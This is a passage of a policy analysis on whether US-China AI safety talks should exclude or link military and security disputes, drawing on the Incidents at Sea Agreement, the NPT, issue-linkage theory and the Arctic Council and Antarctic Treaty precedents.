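In April 1980 the US Navy sent the USS *Harlan County* to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises, and Washington claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the Incidents at Sea agreement six times in eight days. Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations* (2022) reports that American navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché and that, after two more incidents, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the annual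 review. The review was already in doubt because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Disputes elsewhere could therefore disrupt even an agreement among naval officers, though this one survived and outlasted the Soviet Union.

The most dramatic clash arose over an issue the negotiators had left out. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* in Soviet waters in the Black Sea, where Washington believed its ships had a right of passage. The following year the two governments settled their dispute over that right in a joint statement.

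It is hard to say how many collisions the agreement prevented. The Soviet navy changed its strategy over the years, so a fall in incidents could reflect fewer close encounters as well as better behaviour. But the agreement gave the two navies a routine for dealing with dangerous manoeuvres, so an attaché could raise them without involving the two leaders.

The model also spread, at least among armed forces. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements that Greece, Portugal and Turkey reached with Moscow. In June 1989 the superpowers signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which extended beyond the sea and covered interference with each other's command networks. Haas expected joint work on defence to spill over less than common markets do, and in this case it did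 spread, but only into neighbouring military subjects.

The main lesson for AI is that a military agreement can be narrow. In 1972, the negotiators kept their agreement manageable by leaving out fleet sizes and a legal dispute, but it still covered the navies. An AI body could likewise exclude chip controls and Taiwan while discussing what happens when two drones collide.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, describes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's idea of an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, especially in the air and at sea. Some rules from the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement would need rewriting, since a ban on dazzling officers on the bridge serves little purpose when a ship has no crew. The owner of an autonomous ship would have to make sure that it recognised the other side's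 signals, and would be responsible if it did not.

### The non-proliferation precedent

Governments have also made a much larger bargain over a military technology, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare ways of governing powerful technologies with military uses and find only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. Under this option, which they call "NPT+", states that already have the technology stop it from spreading, and norms limit how they may use it. They know of no clear case in which great powers agreed not to develop a potent weapon that nothing else could readily replace.

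The non-proliferation precedent counts against leaving security out, because a non-proliferation regime is a security agreement from the start. Such a regime also suits two rivals who are well ahead of everyone else, since both would keep their lead over outsiders, as in Snidal's account of relative gains. Misuse by non-state actors, the topic that Tsinghua CISS ranks first, would fit easily within it.

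Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons. Only specialists handle nuclear materials, whereas billions of people will use AI on ordinary devices, and thieves can easily copy software. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that the nuclear treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Stigma was only one barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, which are also hard to build. McNamara suggests starting with narrower military topics, such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though in January 2024 he thought even that was unlikely to succeed soon.

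An AI non-proliferation agreement might control advanced chips much as nuclear agreements control uranium, since governments can track them. But the United States already restricts their sale to China. Chip controls are therefore both the most practical means of enforcement and one of the most contentious issues between the two governments, so negotiators could hardly leave them off the agenda.

### Secrecy, cheating and China's record

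Critics of military talks say diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing. Stokes and Remler answer that talks let American officials state firmly how they would respond to particular behaviour, which can strengthen deterrence. They add that if Beijing walks out, Washington will look responsible and Beijing will not.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An inspector can count the explosives in a store without making them less useful, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it. Great powers have never accepted monitoring as intrusive as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of regional powers. The Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no inspections because each crew could see what the other ship did. Rules for drone encounters could work the same way, but promises about human control could not, because an observer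 cannot tell whether a person or a program gave an order.

Participants in the 2023 workshop could not say which behaviour by an AI model would count as an incident, or what would induce anyone to report it accurately. A government has good reason to admit an accident that its rival is about to notice and might mistake for an attack, but much less reason to report a failure inside its own military network that nobody else would see. A military incident channel would therefore do more to prevent escalation than to help researchers learn from failures.

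Stokes and Remler concede that China complied poorly with its 2015 cybersecurity deal with the United States, in which both governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. But they argue that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting new limits on American capabilities. This reduces what the United States would lose if China cheated, but it gives China no new reason to comply.

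The choice of subject may give rival governments a reason to keep an agreement. A government that steals trade secrets gains most when its victim keeps the agreement, and it can deny the theft. But a navy that ignores rules against collisions endangers its own ships, and the other side can see the violation. By this standard, physical encounters between autonomous vehicles are a better first subject than cyber operations, although a cyberattack could leave the two governments far less time to avoid a war.

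## The case for separate tracks or a joint bargain

Two governments that want both shared safety tests and rules for military AI can pursue them at the same time. They can hold separate civilian and military talks, so that if one breaks down, the other can continue. Or they can negotiate several subjects together and trade a concession on one for a gain on another, which political scientists call issue linkage. Supporters of linkage accept a greater risk of failure because they think some agreements will never be reached on their own.

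### A civilian body and a military channel

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, proposes one version of separate tracks in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On military questions, he wants the Chinese and U.S. governments to build on principles they already share, above all human control over nuclear weapons, instead of rushing into technical cooperation. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, while unofficial experts discuss whether to extend it to other strategic weapons. He sees room for much more cooperation on civilian questions, including joint work on loss of control, terrorist misuse, unemployment and disaster forecasting. The military track would move more slowly because neither government will reveal much about its nuclear forces,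 and neither could easily check the other's claims.

Separate tracks would also let each government send the right people. In both the US and China, the specialists who can test advanced models usually lack the power to make commitments, and the officials who have that power cannot assess the models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The US government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does not control which models companies release. The State Department's arms control bureau is the natural body to handle talks on escalation, but Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would suit talks on testing and releasing commercial models. In China, the foreign ministry can negotiate principles but cannot direct the armed forces, which follow AI advances through their own channel.

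Asia Society therefore expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, security and diplomatic officials would supervise them, and the governments would add narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks that both sides recognise. Governments have already divided another dual-use field at the United Nations, where one body handles the peaceful uses of outer space and another handles weapons there.

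Even with separate staff, the two tracks would not be fully independent, because the same leaders decide whether each continues and could cancel both to punish a rival. But a deadlock among officers over drones would no longer stop engineers from comparing tests, because the engineers' agenda would not depend on the officers' agreement.

### How one issue can pay for another

James Sebenius argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators should treat the list of issues as something they can change, though they usually take it as given. He showed that adding or subtracting an issue can create a "zone of possible agreement", a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Doing so can also shrink or destroy such a zone, or help a powerful party extract a one-sided gain.

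Duncan Snidal, whose work on relative gains appeared earlier, later helped generalize this idea. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) proposed that states include more issues in an agreement when they disagree more sharply over how to share its gains. If one measure mainly benefits some states and burdens others, a second measure with the opposite effect can compensate the losers.

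In an invented example, state A wants a joint standard for testing AI models, and state B wants relief from A's controls on chip exports. The numbers are each state's gains or losses compared with having no agreement.

| Measure | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing standard alone | +3 | −1 |
| Chip relief alone | −1 | +3 |
| Standard and chip relief together | +2 | +2 |
| Military limit alone | −4 | +1 |
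| All three together | −2 | +3 |

B refuses the standard without chip relief, and A refuses chip relief without the standard. If they adopt both, each gains 2. A body that could discuss only testing could not reach this deal, however skilled its delegates.

Linkage also helps with Grieco's problem of relative gains. Here the gains are equal, so even a very suspicious state has no reason to value the deal less. Real negotiators cannot balance gains so exactly, but they have more ways to even them out when they negotiate over more than one issue.

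Enforcement gives states another reason to widen an agreement. If A restores its chip controls, B can stop applying the standard, and both know this in advance. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of a US government that faces domestic pressure to tax European wine but holds back because it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef. They also point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which linked civilian and military issues by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

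The evidence for the general claim is thin. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) reviewed eight case studies that tested its ideas, but only two dealt with this claim. A study of environmental agreements strongly supported it. Where some countries pollute and others suffer, the polluters have no reason to join an agreement that can only punish them, so the victims may have to pay them to stop. A study of aviation was weak evidence against it, because the aviation rules already covered so many forms of competition between airlines that governments did not need to bring in outside issues. Neither study concerned an agreement between military rivals. Even if the claim is right about which agreements states choose to write, it does not follow that broad agreements last longer than narrow ones.

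### When the package grows too large

Suppose B now asks for a limit on some military use of AI. The limit would make A worse off by 4 and B better off by 1. A's gain of 2 from the smaller package becomes a loss of 2, so A leaves the talks, and both states lose a deal they had already found.

B could try to save the larger package by offering A something else, but this would be a poor use of its concessions. The two-part deal produces a total gain of 4, whereas all three measures together produce a total gain of 1, so the two states would have less to divide even if B compensated A. In this example, adding chip relief makes agreement on the testing standard possible, but also adding the military limit prevents agreement on both. An agenda can therefore be too narrow or too wide, and we can't tell which from the number of issues alone.

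Adding a military measure can improve the chip deal. For example, a rule against collisions between drone ships might be worth +1 to each state. But that rule would also succeed on its own, so the states have little reason to tie it to the chip deal. If they did, a later quarrel over chips could end a rule that both still wanted. Linkage makes most sense for measures that at least one side would otherwise refuse.

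Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that a wide agenda makes bargaining slower and lets a party hold up the whole agreement to demand more for itself. A failure on one issue can also make everything linked to it fail. They expect states to add issues only until the drawbacks of adding another would outweigh the benefits.

Sebenius adds that linkage requires a lot of information and can have unforeseen effects. Both states in the example can read the table, but in a real negotiation B cannot look up A's true losses, so A has a strong incentive to claim that it would lose 3 from chip relief when it would lose only 1.

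### Whether chips belong in the bargain

Chip controls are the obvious security dispute to link to AI safety cooperation because Beijing wants them eased and Washington can do it. Chinese officials have already raised them in AI talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that at the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Chinese side objected strongly to the controls while the American side complained about misuse of AI, including by China. In a separate commentary on those talks, Geopolitechs said that most Chinese experts worried more about their country's right to develop AI than about the extreme risks that preoccupied Americans.

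Chinese experts who dislike US export controls do not necessarily want to trade safety measures for their removal. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, criticises Washington for treating AI as a matter of export controls and national security, but her proposals concern incident communication, safety testing, and confidence-building on military AI and cyber operations. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her calling a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and urging a focus on narrow areas where interests overlap.

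The same newsletter summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. She wants a limited agenda, but one that includes red lines for AI in nuclear command, so she would not exclude all military subjects. She also insists on reciprocity. China would share incident reports and testing methods, but it would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone had designed. Her main worry about scope is that safety could become an excuse for new restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres gives this worry some basis. An agreement not to use the safety talks to justify new controls would meet part of her concern without requiring Washington to lift existing ones.

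Americans are divided too. Mallaby would consider trading looser chip controls for a safety pact, while MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire would keep chips out of the talks. One reason to exclude them is that the chips may matter more than anything China could offer in return. According to Fudan University, the American AI company Anthropic argued in a May 2026 report that advanced chips remain essential for training the most capable models. Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories could cut the American lead to a few months by exploiting gaps in the controls, using computing power abroad and relying on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

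Anyone who accepts that argument will think the example greatly understates what A gives up by granting chip relief. If relief sets A back by 4 instead of 1, the two-part deal leaves A worse off by 1, and A should refuse it. But someone who expects an uncontrolled AI system to cause a disaster soon may value the testing standard at 10, and then the same deal leaves A well ahead even if relief sets it back by 4. Much of the dispute over trading chips for safety is about these two values, and negotiation theory cannot settle it.

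The two concessions also differ in how easily a government can take them back. Washington can stop issuing licences, but it cannot recover chips that Chinese companies have already installed, whereas Beijing could stop applying a testing standard at any time. A cautious American negotiator would therefore want to release chips in stages, each depending on evidence that China had kept its side of the bargain. This would reduce the loss from cheating, but it would also give the two governments something new to quarrel over at every stage.

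Even if negotiators leave chips out, they may run into export controls when they discuss testing. In *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, MacCarthy (2026) says American officials now use these controls to decide which AI models the public may use and which only approved users may have. Some Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model without access to it. Asia Society warns that Washington may hear such a request as one for sensitive technology. A body that wants to avoid the dispute would therefore also have to leave out model access, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose.

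### An empty military track

Separate tracks protect civilian work, but they don't make military agreement more attractive. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, thinks neither country will voluntarily give up an advantage in military AI. He thinks both want to use the technology to shift the military balance in their favour as well as to defend what they have. Negotiators on a military track might therefore have almost nothing to discuss.

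Qi does see a common interest in preventing nuclear escalation. AI can enter a nuclear decision at many points before a launch order, such as when it sorts intelligence or recommends a response. A promise of human control means little unless the two sides work out what it requires at each of these points. Sun also recommends breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps to find the specific dangers, though he leaves much of the early work to unofficial talks.

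James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American with experience of negotiating with China, is just as cautious. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, he rejected arms control as a framework for now. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he cited different views of the risks and a lack of data, and thought that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

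One remedy is to give the military channel a single task. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends starting with the most tractable subjects, perhaps in a working group on one or two of them, as the governments did in 2024 with nuclear command. A group assigned to discuss "military AI" in general could easily spend a year arguing over its agenda, while a group on encounters between drone ships would have incidents to review every year, as the American and Soviet navies did.

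Separate tracks can also prevent a deal that would benefit both governments. If a military limit would leave A worse off by 1 but B better off by 3, B could compensate A with a civilian concession and still gain. On strictly separate tracks, B's officers can't offer that concession in exchange for the limit, because only officials on the civilian track can make it.

### One dispute that blocks the rest

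Washington and Beijing can already make linked bargains in the economic talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. Before the two met in New York, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agenda would be flexible and would include AI, trade and rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. The same officials could therefore exchange a concession on chips for one on testing or rare earths without creating a new forum.

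The same arrangement makes it easy for either side to block AI safety talks over other disputes. One could refuse to discuss testing until it got its way on tariffs, and the other might respond with its own demand. So far the American government has not publicly offered to trade chips for safety. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that in a November speech, Bessent presented exchanges on testing and incident alerts as something to pursue while the two countries kept competing.

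The governments could limit the danger by bargaining only over measures that need a bargain. The AI incident channel may not need one, because each country benefits from hearing about a dangerous failure in the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting it with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, and expanding from there. China Daily quotes him as calling this a "piecemeal solution". But a testing standard that one side considers a burden may well require a concession in return. Either government could still threaten to close the incident channel over chips, but closing it would mean losing warnings that it wants.

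## What the Arctic Council shows

Much of the argument about AI talks rests on theory because the talks have barely begun. The Arctic Council has a longer record. Its eight members (Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States) agreed at the start to exclude military questions, and it has worked under that rule for thirty years. Russia has attacked Ukraine twice in that time. The first attack barely affected the Council's work, but the second stopped it, and only part has resumed.

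### How military security came off the agenda

The idea of an Arctic council owed much to disarmament proposals. In a speech in Murmansk in October 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for a nuclear-free zone in the Nordic countries and limits on naval activity in northern waters. *Canada and the Origins of the Arctic Council* (Lackenbauer and Dean, 2021) traces how Canadian campaigners took up the idea of Arctic disarmament. The Inuit Circumpolar Conference, which speaks for Inuit in four countries, had wanted a demilitarised Arctic since 1977. In 1990 an independent panel under the political scientist Franklyn Griffiths and the Inuit leader Rosemarie Kuptana began drafting a plan for a council. The panel wanted members to set the agenda by consensus, with no subject formally forbidden, so that they could discuss military matters if they chose.

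Some Indigenous organisations had other priorities. The Dene Nation, for example, complained that the panel's draft said too much about arms control and too little about managing the environment together.

The US government refused to discuss military questions in such a forum. Officials in Washington told panel members in March 1991 that arms control was "off limits", and the US Navy opposed the whole project. In spring 1992 the US government tried to persuade the other Arctic governments to stay away from the first round of talks. They came anyway, and the United States sent only observers. American diplomats also distrusted an open agenda because they feared that a broad idea of security, which included the environment, would later bring military questions onto the agenda.

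By the end of 1991, Canada's own officials had largely dropped military security as a subject for the council. They thought it belonged in other forums and did not expect the council to deal with it, but they saw no need to forbid it in writing. They reasoned that the Soviet nuclear weapons based in the Arctic threatened the whole world rather than the region, and that the Soviet Union insisted on negotiating reductions only with the United States. By then, Canada and the United States disagreed mainly about whether to write the exclusion down.

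The Clinton administration joined the talks in earnest in 1995, and the eight governments signed the *1996 Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* in Ottawa on 19 September 1996. As Washington wanted, a footnote said that the Council "should not deal with matters related to military security". Evan Bloom, who worked on the Council's creation as a State Department lawyer, confirms that his government would not accept a military mandate. In *Can the Arctic Council overcome a 'governance vacuum' on its own?*, Bloom (2026) adds that Washington valued the Council largely as a place to talk to Russia in fairly friendly conditions.

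Even without the footnote, the United States could have blocked any military proposal, because members decide by consensus. But it would have had to do so openly, perhaps at meeting after meeting, and the footnote let members avoid that argument.

The clearest benefit of the carve-out was that it helped bring the Council into existence. The Americans would not accept a military agenda. Russia and the Nordic countries were not prepared to join Canada in a council without the United States, according to a Canadian participant whom Lackenbauer and Dean cite. If Canada had insisted on a military agenda, there would probably have been no council. The carve-out was not enough by itself, since the Americans also worried about limits on oil and mining in Alaska and about the legal status of Indigenous peoples.

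### What the Council achieved

The members could still discuss every other common Arctic issue. Most of the Council's work takes place in six working groups of experts, and six Indigenous organisations take part in its discussions without a vote. David Balton and Stirling Haig review the Council's results in the Belfer Center's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, published in February 2026. A 2004 assessment drew the world's attention to how fast the region was warming, and a 2009 study of shipping led to better management of the growing traffic. The Council also supported more than 130 joint projects, from cleaning up polluted sites to preventing suicide in remote communities.

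The eight governments also used the Council to negotiate three binding agreements: one on search and rescue in 2011, one on oil spills in 2013, and one in 2017 that made it easier for scientists to work across borders. This was considerable progress for a body that rests on a political declaration without legal force. The science agreement is evidence about the carve-out, because the United States and Russia signed it three years after Russia seized Crimea.

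Excluding military security did not prevent quarrels over the subjects that remained. In 2019 the members' foreign ministers met in Rovaniemi, Finland, and failed to agree on a joint declaration. The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Arctic Exceptionalism* attributes the failure to US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's objection to the term "climate change". The second Trump administration raised the same objection when Norway handed the chair to Denmark in May 2025. A change of government in one country was enough to make climate a political subject, though it had looked like a safe technical one in 1996.

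### Two attacks on Ukraine

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions on Russian oil and gas projects in the Arctic, but the Council kept working. The United States became chair in April 2015, with plans to work on ocean safety, living conditions and climate change.

The region's defence chiefs had also been meeting outside the Council, but those meetings lapsed. *Arctic Council Initiatives to Sustain Arctic Cooperation* (Collins, Sfraga and colleagues, 2015) reports the conclusions of 45 experts, officials and campaigners who met in Washington that February. They described the defence chiefs' meetings as "in abeyance" and wanted governments to revive them as soon as conditions allowed. They thought coast guard chiefs should keep meeting whatever happened, because accidents at sea would occur even while relations were poor.

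Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while it chaired the Council. On 3 March the other seven members announced they were pausing their participation, and work later resumed in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The seven stop taking part in all Council work |
| June 2022 | They resume projects that do not involve Russia, about 60 percent of the total |
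| May 2023 | Russia hands the chair to Norway after quiet talks |
| September 2023 | New guidelines let the working groups resume through written communication |
| February 2024 | All eight members agree that the working groups may meet online |
| May 2025 | Denmark takes the chair, and the Council announces new projects for the first time since the invasion |
| June 2026 | Denmark completes three trial consultations, in small groups, with governments, Indigenous organisations and working groups |

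The Council's political work has not resumed. According to the Norwegian government's *The Arctic Council*, ministers have not met since the invasion, and senior officials have held no formal meetings in person. Members handed over the chair by video in 2023 and 2025. Balton and Haig find that projects move slowly and unevenly. Online meetings across so many time zones can last only a few hours, and people in remote communities often have poor connections.

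Russia has stopped paying its share of the secretariat's costs. In 2025 it also blocked a Dutch proposal, which other members supported, for a workshop on search and rescue and disaster relief. Kenneth Høegh, the Greenlander who chairs the Council's senior officials, travels from member to member because they cannot all sit down together. In an interview in *Kenneth Høegh's mission to keep the Arctic talking* (Thorsson, 2026), he called the Council "alive and kicking" but admitted that full diplomatic cooperation was missing.

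The United States has strained the Council in a different way, because President Trump wants to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. According to the Quincy Institute's *Restraint and Diplomacy in Arctic Policy*, early in 2026 he refused to rule out force and threatened eight European countries with tariffs before announcing the "framework of a future deal". Høegh would not discuss the matter with Thorsson. Another Danish official said the American, Danish and Greenlandic governments were handling it in a separate, discreet process.

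The 1996 footnote does not cover territorial disputes. Høegh and his colleagues have in effect made a habit of extending its exclusion to a dispute between two allies, which its drafters never foresaw. The habit has held so far, and experts from all eight countries still take part in the working groups. But a threat is easier to ignore than an invasion, and Denmark badly wants to keep the United States engaged in the region.

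### Why the second crisis did more damage

The same exclusion rule was in force in 2014 and 2022, so it cannot explain why the Council fared so differently. The most obvious explanation is the size of the shock. In 2014 Western governments imposed limited sanctions and kept many contacts open. In 2022 they faced an attempt to conquer a large European country, and they set out to isolate Russia diplomatically. Torsten Kjølby Nielsen, Denmark's senior Arctic official, told Thorsson that he did not expect a normal Council "without a satisfactory solution to the war in Ukraine".

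Russia's turn as chair may have made the disruption worse in 2022, since the other seven members would have had to attend meetings it ran, whereas Canada held the chair in 2014. But this explains at most part of the first year's disruption, because ministers did not start meeting again when Norway took over.

Russia's interests explain more about why the Council still exists. About half of the Arctic is Russian, and the Quincy brief argues that Moscow stays largely because the Council gives it equal standing with Washington. Russia did not leave the Council in either crisis, but in September 2023 it left the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, a smaller body to which the United States does not belong.

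Russian officials still express interest in the Arctic Council. In August 2026, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov wrote that Russia was ready to resume the council's full work if the other members respected every member's interests, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия готова к возобновлению работы Арктического совета, заявил Лавров* (2026). The next month, another Russian diplomat denied that Moscow was looking to replace the council, as reported in Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026).

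Low stakes only partly explain when governments keep cooperating. A government risks little by letting its scientists discuss wildfires with a rival's scientists, which may be why nobody stopped them in 2014. But it also loses little in the short run by stopping them, so suspending the Council was an easy way for the seven other members to condemn Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Western governments did not treat every technical body the same way. Balton and Haig point out that Western officials still meet Russians in person at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, and at yearly conferences under an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The Arctic Coast Guard Forum excluded Russia over the war, but a similar forum for the North Pacific, which also includes the United States and China, kept Russia and has run joint drills for rescues and oil spills.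 Both forums did much the same work, so the subject alone cannot explain why only one kept Russia.

The Arctic Council's reputation is a likely reason for the difference. It had become a symbol of good relations between Russia and the West, so meeting Russian officials there would have looked like approval in a way that a fisheries meeting did not. If so, the Council's success gave Western states more reason to suspend their work with it.

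According to Lackenbauer and Dean, most commentators give the exclusion rule considerable credit for how well the Council worked after 2014. The suspension of the defence chiefs' meetings partly supports this view. If generals and environmental experts had shared one organisation, a government that wanted to suspend military contacts might have suspended the environmental work too. But governments commonly cut military contacts first when they want to punish a rival, so they might well have spared the environmental work in 2014 even without the rule.

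The two crises therefore support only the modest claim that keeping military questions out probably helped the Council through a moderate crisis but did not protect it from a severe one. The rule may also have helped the Council recover, because Norway could restart the working groups without reopening any argument about troops. There is no comparable body with a military agenda to test this against.

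### Military risk without a forum

Thirty years of joint work in the Arctic did not lead to lasting military cooperation. The closest it came was the search and rescue agreement and the contacts between coast guards. The defence chiefs met for a time but stopped when relations worsened, which is when contact between armed forces is most useful.

Meanwhile, military activity grew. Russia made its Northern Fleet a separate military district in 2021. In 2024, Russian and Chinese bombers flew together through the zone off Alaska where the United States identifies approaching aircraft. Finland and Sweden joined NATO after the invasion of Ukraine, so seven of the Council's eight members now belong to NATO, which Russia, the eighth, regards as a threat. Lavrov accuses NATO of turning the Arctic into a theatre of confrontation. *Lavrov's Arctic narrative overlooks Russia's role in rising NATO tensions*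 (Bouffard, 2026) replies that Russia's own war drove Finland and Sweden to join.

Critics of the carve-out can fairly say that the Arctic's main forum had nothing to offer on any of this. But a military mandate would not necessarily have prevented it. The war that did most to divide the region began far to the south, over questions that no Arctic body could have settled. And if generals had met through the Council, it might have stopped meeting in 2014 instead of 2022.

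When governments leave a subject out of one forum because another covers it, they are relying on the other forum to last. Some Arctic military risks were already covered elsewhere. The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave the American and Soviet navies a way to deal with dangerous encounters on the high seas, including in the Arctic. The Canadian officials who gave up on a military agenda in 1991 were counting on nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow to deal with the most dangerous weapons in the region. That was sensible then, but New START has since expired, and the Council's members have no agreed way to take up the issues it covered.

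### Restoring the separation or building a security forum

People who want the old arrangement back often speak of "Arctic exceptionalism", the idea that the region can stay out of disputes between the great powers. In June 2025 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, and the Arctic Institute held a workshop on how to restore it. The participants considered climate change more dangerous than military rivalry and wanted the Council to resume its work in full.

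The workshop's summary also acknowledges that successive American governments tried to improve relations with Russia by starting with minor matters of shared interest, and that this failed because the largest disagreements "often boiled over". It predicts that joint work in the Arctic will fail until the two countries deal with their differences over European security. Inis Claude had a similar doubt about functionalism seventy years ago. If the workshop is right, the Arctic can be an exception to the rivalry between the two countries only when their relations elsewhere are already tolerable.

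Balton and Haig have a smaller aim. They accept that the members cannot resume normal cooperation during the war, but they want each working group to meet in person at least once before Denmark's term ends in 2027. They argue that this is in the West's own interest, because scientists judging how fast permafrost is thawing need measurements from Siberia that satellites cannot fully replace.

Western governments have resisted any relaxation because they fear it would reward Russia and make its war look normal. Russia's position gives them some reason for concern. In October 2026 its foreign ministry again called for full Council work and for contacts free of politics, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД России рассказал о важности восстановления работы Арктического совета* (2026). Strictly separating cooperation from security disputes suits a government that wants to be an ordinary Arctic partner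 while it is at war. That drawback has to be weighed against the loss of the data.

Others think the Arctic needs a forum for discussing military issues. In *The Future of Arctic Governance in a Fractured Geopolitical Landscape*, the analyst Nima Khorrami argues that the Council is losing its relevance because it is not allowed to discuss the questions that now matter most. He proposes a new or reformed body, modelled loosely on the UN Security Council, with authority over military deployments, maritime security and climate change. The United States and Russia would each have a permanent veto, and the other six states would share a third veto that rotates with the chair. Indigenous peoples would have permanent seats with a say in decisions.

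Khorrami concedes that the vetoes could paralyse the new body. It would have fewer vetoes than the present Council, where any of the eight members can block a decision. But Russia and the United States have the strongest armed forces in the region, and each could block action on its own deployments. The proposal would give the two countries somewhere to discuss military risks, which is worth something, but it would give the other six little power to restrain them.

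The Quincy brief suggests starting with practical measures, namely an Arctic hotline for reporting incidents and a shared system for tracking ships. Arms control talks would follow, beginning with smaller military exercises. China would take part in all of these, although it is only an observer at the Council.

Lloyd Axworthy, who was Canada's foreign minister when the Council began, has proposed a parallel forum for Canada and the Nordic countries. Bloom doubts they need another forum, especially one for security. The group might help its members coordinate, but it could do little to prevent a misunderstanding between Russia and the United States because it would include neither country.

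The experts who met in Washington in 2015 proposed the simpler solution of reviving the defence chiefs' meetings and leaving the Council as it was, which would keep military talks on a separate track. Those meetings lapsed after 2014 and, if revived, might not survive another crisis. But the scientists kept working when the meetings stopped, so governments would risk little by trying again.

### How far the case carries to AI

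These works are about the Arctic, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The events of 1996 may be the most useful part of the case. The United States would not join a body that could discuss its armed forces, and Canada gave up that agenda so that it would join. If the American or Chinese government takes the same position on military AI, a joint body may be possible only if it leaves that subject out.

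Leaving out security disputes would probably limit cooperation on AI safety more than it limited cooperation in the Arctic. A survey of thawing permafrost reveals very little about a rival's submarines, so the Council could leave out armed forces and still have plenty to study. With AI, the technology in dispute is itself the military asset. Khorrami observes that even Arctic science is losing its neutrality as governments tie research and technology more closely to defence, and AI research is much more closely tied to defence from the start.

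A body with only two members is also more fragile. When the other seven members stopped working with Russia, they could still continue about 60 percent of the Council's projects. If Beijing or Washington leaves a bilateral AI dialogue, no joint work remains.

Delay also matters more for AI. After the invasion, eighteen months passed before the Council's working groups could deal with all eight members again, even in writing. Wildfire research can survive such a break, but an incident channel that stops working for eighteen months is useless, particularly when the two governments trust each other least. The fisheries agreement suggests a partial remedy, since its members kept meeting while the much better-known Council was paused. Washington and Beijing could set up the incident channel under a plain technical agreement, separate from the presidents' dialogue. A president who wanted to show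 anger over Taiwan could then cancel the dialogue without cutting off the warnings.

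## What the Antarctic Treaty shows

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 dealt with military bases, nuclear explosions and rival territorial claims in one binding agreement. The founders of the Arctic Council, by contrast, left military security out when they created it in 1996.

Governments secured a lasting peace in Antarctica by negotiating over security, but people still often cite the treaty as a triumph of science over politics. The prologue to *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace*, edited by Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas (2025), says that cooperation there has prevailed over national interests. When the treaty's members met in Hiroshima in May 2026, a Japanese minister called it "one of the most remarkable successes in international cooperation", according to *New Zealand reaffirms commitment to Antarctica at annual meetings* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026).

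### What the governments agreed

Four of the fourteen articles in *The Antarctic Treaty* matter most here. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", listing bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests only as examples. Armed forces may still support research, which is useful because they own many of the ships and aircraft that can reach the stations. Article V bans the dumping of radioactive waste and all nuclear explosions, including any that a government might call peaceful.

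Article VII lets the countries with a vote, known as consultative parties, send observers to inspect any station at any time, as well as equipment, ships that are unloading and aircraft on the ground. The consultative parties are the twelve original signatories and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, 29 in all today. Every member must also give advance notice of its expeditions and of any military personnel or equipment it sends.

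Article IV freezes the territorial claims. A country concedes nothing by joining the treaty, activity in Antarctica while the treaty is in force cannot strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

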